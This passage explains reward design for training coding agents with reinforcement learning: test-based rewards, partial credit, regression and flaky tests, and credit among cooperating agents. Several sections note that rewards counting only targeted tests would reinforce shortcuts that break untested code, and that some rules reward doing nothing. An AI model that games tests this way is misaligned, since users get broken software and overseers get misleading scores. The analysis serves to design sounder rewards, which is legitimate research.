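Many training methods have the model attempt each task several times and compare the rewards. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, subtract the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's own reward, and the difference is its advantage. If two of eight attempts pass:

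```
passing attempt:   1 - 1/7  =   0.86
failing attempt:   0 - 2/7  =  -0.29
```

A positive advantage makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely, so if a passing patch also broke a feature that no test covers, training reinforces the mistake along with the fix. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The main argument for partial credit is that only 47.9% of the groups of attempts in the experiment by Xu and colleagues gave any signal under the all-or-nothing rule.

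### One patch under three rules

Suppose a task has three targeted tests and 200 regression tests. One patch passes all the targeted tests but only 190 of the regression tests. Here is how three rules would score it, along with three other patches:

| Tests passed | All targeted tests must pass | All tests must pass | Fraction of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 targeted, 190 of 200 regression | 1 | 0 | 193/203 = 0.951 |
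| 0 of 3 targeted, 200 of 200 regression (no change made) | 0 | 0 | 200/203 = 0.985 |
| 2 of 3 targeted, 200 of 200 regression | 0 | 0 | 202/203 = 0.995 |
| 3 of 3 targeted, 200 of 200 regression | 1 | 1 | 203/203 = 1 |

If only the targeted tests count, a patch that breaks ten old tests gets full reward. The all-or-nothing rule rejects that patch but gives it the same score as doing nothing. On long tasks, this rule can leave a great deal of progress uncredited. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests but scored zero.

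If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the first patch ranks last, below the patch that did nothing, because regression tests greatly outnumber targeted ones. When Xu and colleagues scored real patches this way, the average penalty for a net loss of working behaviour was 3.71 times the average reward for a net gain. They also trained Qwen3-30B, a small open model, with this reward. Late in that run, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to patches that left the share of passing tests unchanged. The model's score stayed below its starting level for 30 training steps, and they stopped the run.

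One remedy is to calculate separate pass rates for targeted and regression tests and take their harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. The four patches would then score 0.97, 0, 0.8 and 1. This score no longer rewards doing nothing, but the first patch still loses very little for breaking ten tests.

CodeLift, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, puts tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches into one group. It gives more weight to groups that fewer distinct patches pass. If the four patches in the table were the only attempts, the weights would be:

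| Group of tests | Patches that fail it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the targeted tests | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| The third targeted test | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Ten regression tests | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| The other 190 regression tests | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The patches would score 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in the order of the first table. The 190 tests that no attempt broke have no weight, but any of them would regain weight if an attempt broke it. Ten tests that always fail together count as one, so a typo that makes a whole file fail no longer dominates the score.

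These are the results for single attempts after training with each rule:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00% | 12.17% |
| All tests must pass | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| CodeLift's weights | 35.83% | 19.88% |
| CodeLift's weights, plus credit for intermediate steps | 38.30% | 20.16% |

Balancing old and new tests with the harmonic mean performed only as well as the all-or-nothing rule. CodeLift's weights did better, but the researchers trained each version once, and their confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs, so a gain of 1.2 points on Verified could easily be chance.

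The evidence on partial credit in contest programming is mixed. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that partial credit beat all-or-nothing rewards with several sets of tests, but *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found no consistent gain in final performance. Contest programs are also written from scratch, so the reward can't include credit for preserving existing behaviour.

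Another compromise is to give partial credit but keep it below the reward for a full solution. *ExecCritic* (2026) shows the agent the result of one targeted test. A patch that passes both this test and the official evaluation receives a reward of 1.5 on the first try or 1.0 after a revision. A patch that passes the targeted test but fails the official evaluation receives only partial credit.

### The missing comparison

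No published experiment seems to train the same model twice, once with regression tests in the reward and once without. CodeLift changes how much the regression tests count but never removes them.

Failed runs give a rough idea of how often the two rules would disagree. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on the DeepSWE benchmark by a model before it had this training. In 84% of them, every regression test still passed. Under a rule that ignored regression tests, only the other 13 or so could have passed, and only if they also passed every targeted test.

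This doesn't show that regression tests can safely be left out, because the runs came from a model not yet trained on either rule. Training that rewarded only the targeted tests would reinforce any shortcut that passed them, including those that break old features, so the breakage could become more common.

### Which tests the training sets run

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built 32,079 training tasks in 20 programming languages for *SWE-rebench V2*. For each task, they ran the project's full test suite before and after the developers' fix, partly to detect side effects. In the shop example, the full suite would include the invoice test, whichever file it was in.

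*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice for OpenSWE, its set of 45,320 Python tasks. An agent writes a script that runs only the tests directly relevant to the issue, and adds new tests where it sees a gap. The tests must fail on the old code and pass with the fix. The script returns one verdict for the whole run, without a separate list of regression tests. The invoice test would probably be left out, because the issue was about prices.

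Together AI describes a third approach, used for DeepSWE-Preview (a model separate from the benchmark of the same name). The reward is 1 if the patch passes a selected sample of targeted and regression tests within five minutes, while the official SWE-bench evaluation allows 30 minutes.

| | SWE-rebench V2 | OpenSWE | DeepSWE-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Full suite | Tests tied to the issue, some newly written | A sample of both kinds |
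| Use in the paper or report | No training run | Fine-tuning on about 13,000 successful runs | Reinforcement learning on 4,500 tasks |
| Reported cost | About 26,400 hours of building containers and $1,900 of model use for setup | $891,000 for the tasks and $576,000 for producing and selecting runs | Six days on 64 H100 processors |

The last figure comes from *DeepSWE*, the project's own account, and equals 9,216 processor-hours. The compute figures in the table aren't comparable because they cover different stages of the work.

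Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example runs. OpenSWE used tests to choose those runs, so a run that broke an untested feature could still be included. Even so, models fine-tuned on these runs scored up to 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, whose grading includes some regression tests. Training on OpenSWE also led to scores 2.6 to 12.2 points higher than training on the first version of SWE-rebench. But the two datasets differ in size and in how their tasks were selected, so the comparison doesn't show that leaving out regression tests is harmless.

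**Flaky tests.** Running more tests catches more breaks, but it also gives a correct patch more chances to fail by accident. Suppose each test fails for no good reason once in 1,000 runs:

```
20 tests:    1 - 0.999^20   =   2% of correct patches get 0
200 tests:   1 - 0.999^200  =  18% of correct patches get 0
```

Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times and kept it only if no test result changed, which removed 970 of 33,049 tasks. Three runs will catch flaky tests that fail often, but they would miss many that fail as rarely as those in the example.

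**Time limits and broken setups.** DeepSWE-Preview gives 0 to a patch that runs out of time, even if it is correct. In contest programming, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* instead sets the time limit at three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. *Li²SAO* excludes attempts from training when the container fails to start, because that failure doesn't reflect the agent's work. *LEGO-RL* reports an incomplete build as a setup failure rather than scoring it 0.

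Cleaning up training data could also remove tasks that teach models to avoid regressions. Badertdinov and colleagues found cases where a model fixed the issue but failed because it broke unrelated code. They label these tasks "test suite coupling" and use other labels for real defects, such as tests that require names the task doesn't state. They suggest filtering out all the labelled tasks at first and bringing some back later, perhaps with partial credit. Filtering without bringing any back would remove many of the tasks where regression tests change whether a solution passes.

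### Full marks for two parts that don't fit

A large task often gets split into parts, and the simplest reward for each part is its own tests. Suppose one agent rewrites the shop's `find_price` and another writes new invoice code. The second agent's tests can't use the new price function yet, so they use a stand-in that returns a plain number:

| Code under test | What `find_price` returns | Result | Reward |
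|---|---|---|---|
| Price function alone | 12.5 and "EUR", as its test expects | Pass | 1 |
| Invoice code with the stand-in | 12.5 | Pass | 1 |
| Merged program | 12.5 and "EUR" | Invoice total is wrong | Not tested |

Both agents get full marks because neither set of tests runs the other agent's real code. The reward therefore doesn't favor compatible parts over mismatched ones. If other attempts fail their own tests, the mismatched parts even get a positive advantage.

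A final integration check runs the merged program, and both rewards depend on the result. The mismatched pair now gets 0, while a pair that agrees on the return type gets 1. The check has to run the program because Git would merge the mismatched pair without reporting a conflict.

The check still doesn't identify which agent was at fault. The program would work if the price function returned a plain number, or if the invoice code accepted a pair. Both repairs pass the test, so choosing between them requires a specification of the interface.

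If both agents receive the shared result as their reward, one can be punished for the other's choices. Suppose the invoice agent writes identical code in eight runs, while the price agent returns a number in four and a pair in the other four:

```
runs that pass:   1 - 3/7  =   0.57
runs that fail:   0 - 4/7  =  -0.57
```

The same invoice code gets a positive advantage four times and a negative one four times. These cancel out over the eight runs, so the shared reward isn't unfair on average, but the noise slows learning. With more agents, the result depends less on each agent's work.

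*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) addresses this problem for teams of agents that do research instead of coding. A helpful report can be part of a failed run, and the main agent can correct a misleading report. The paper therefore uses a judge during training to rate what each report contributed. If the judge can't tell what a report contributed, the agent that wrote it is still trained on the shared result.

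For code, tests could do some of the judging. *COLLATOR* (2026) trains a model to plan the work of other agents by changing one item in a plan, keeping the rest the same and comparing the rewards. A grading program could similarly replace one agent's part with the developers' version and rerun the integration check. In this example, the developers' price function returns a plain number:

| Price function | Invoice code | Integration check |
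|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Agent's | Fail |
| Developers' | Agent's | Pass |
| Agent's | Developers' | Fail |

The results suggest the price function is at fault only because the developers chose to return a plain number. If their version returned a pair, the last two results would be reversed and the invoice code would be at fault. Sometimes both replacements pass, as with the pairs of Linux files that failed only when Carlini's new compiler compiled both. If two agents agreed on their own interface, both replacements could fail even though the merged program works, so it makes sense to run these extra tests only after the merged program fails.

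### Training on merged work and on sequences of changes

No published experiment seems to train coding agents on tests of their merged patches, or on a series of requests where each one starts from the agent's own earlier code, though several projects do part of this.

*CooperBench* grades agents on merged code, but it trains only a small model that resolves textual conflicts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 learned to direct up to 100 other agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its reward combined the final result with two extra terms, whose weights changed during training. *From Delegation to Coordination* reports that training updated only the directing agent. This avoids the need to divide credit among the agents, but the other agents can't learn to write compatible parts.

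*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) comes closer to rewarding a whole program. Its system, RepoFactory, turned real repositories into 10,159 tasks in which an agent builds a complete project from a specification. One step optimises the tasks for valid tests, large scope and heavy dependence between parts. Training on the resulting tasks raised a small open model's score on NL2Repo-Bench by 22.6 points, compared with 17.5 points without this step. Because the step changes all three qualities at once, the extra 5.1 points can't be attributed specifically to the dependence between parts.

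*EvoArena* (2026) arranges changes to a codebase in order, but it uses them to evaluate agents, not train them, and each step starts from the developers' code. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does train agents on successive attempts at a task. After a failure, the agent sees its rejected patch and the test output, then starts again from the original repository, so it never has to build on its earlier patch. Each attempt keeps its own reward, because sharing a later success with the first attempt would reward a patch that had failed. This training raised a small model's first-attempt success on SWE-bench Verified from 27.9% to 41.7%, while training the same model without retries raised it to 38.9%.

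CodeLift's credit for intermediate steps does penalise breakage along the way, although only within one attempt. Whenever the agent runs tests, the system saves the code and later grades it with the hidden tests. In one NumPy task, the agent wrote a correct fix and then rewrote it, breaking five of the eight tests:

| Step | Tests passed | Advantage from the final patch only | Advantage with intermediate credit |
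|---|---|---|---|
| First fix | 8 of 8 | -0.52 | 0.14 |
| Rewrite | 3 of 8 | -0.52 | -0.52 |

If agents had been rewarded only at the end of an attempt, training would have discouraged the good fix as much as the bad rewrite. Late in training, agents that received intermediate credit also broke passing tests less often during an attempt than agents trained with the all-or-nothing rule.

The same idea could extend to a chain of requests, where the reward for each request includes the tests for earlier ones. This would target the most common kind of break in BOBA-Bench, damage to the agent's own earlier work. An agent can't learn to avoid that damage from tasks that start from the developers' code, because those tasks contain none of its earlier work.

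Chains would be slow to run, though, since 20 requests require 20 agent runs before the final result is known. Software tasks are already the slowest of NVIDIA's training environments by far. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* reports using 512 attempts per training step instead of the desired 4,096, mainly because the model can't generate responses fast enough.
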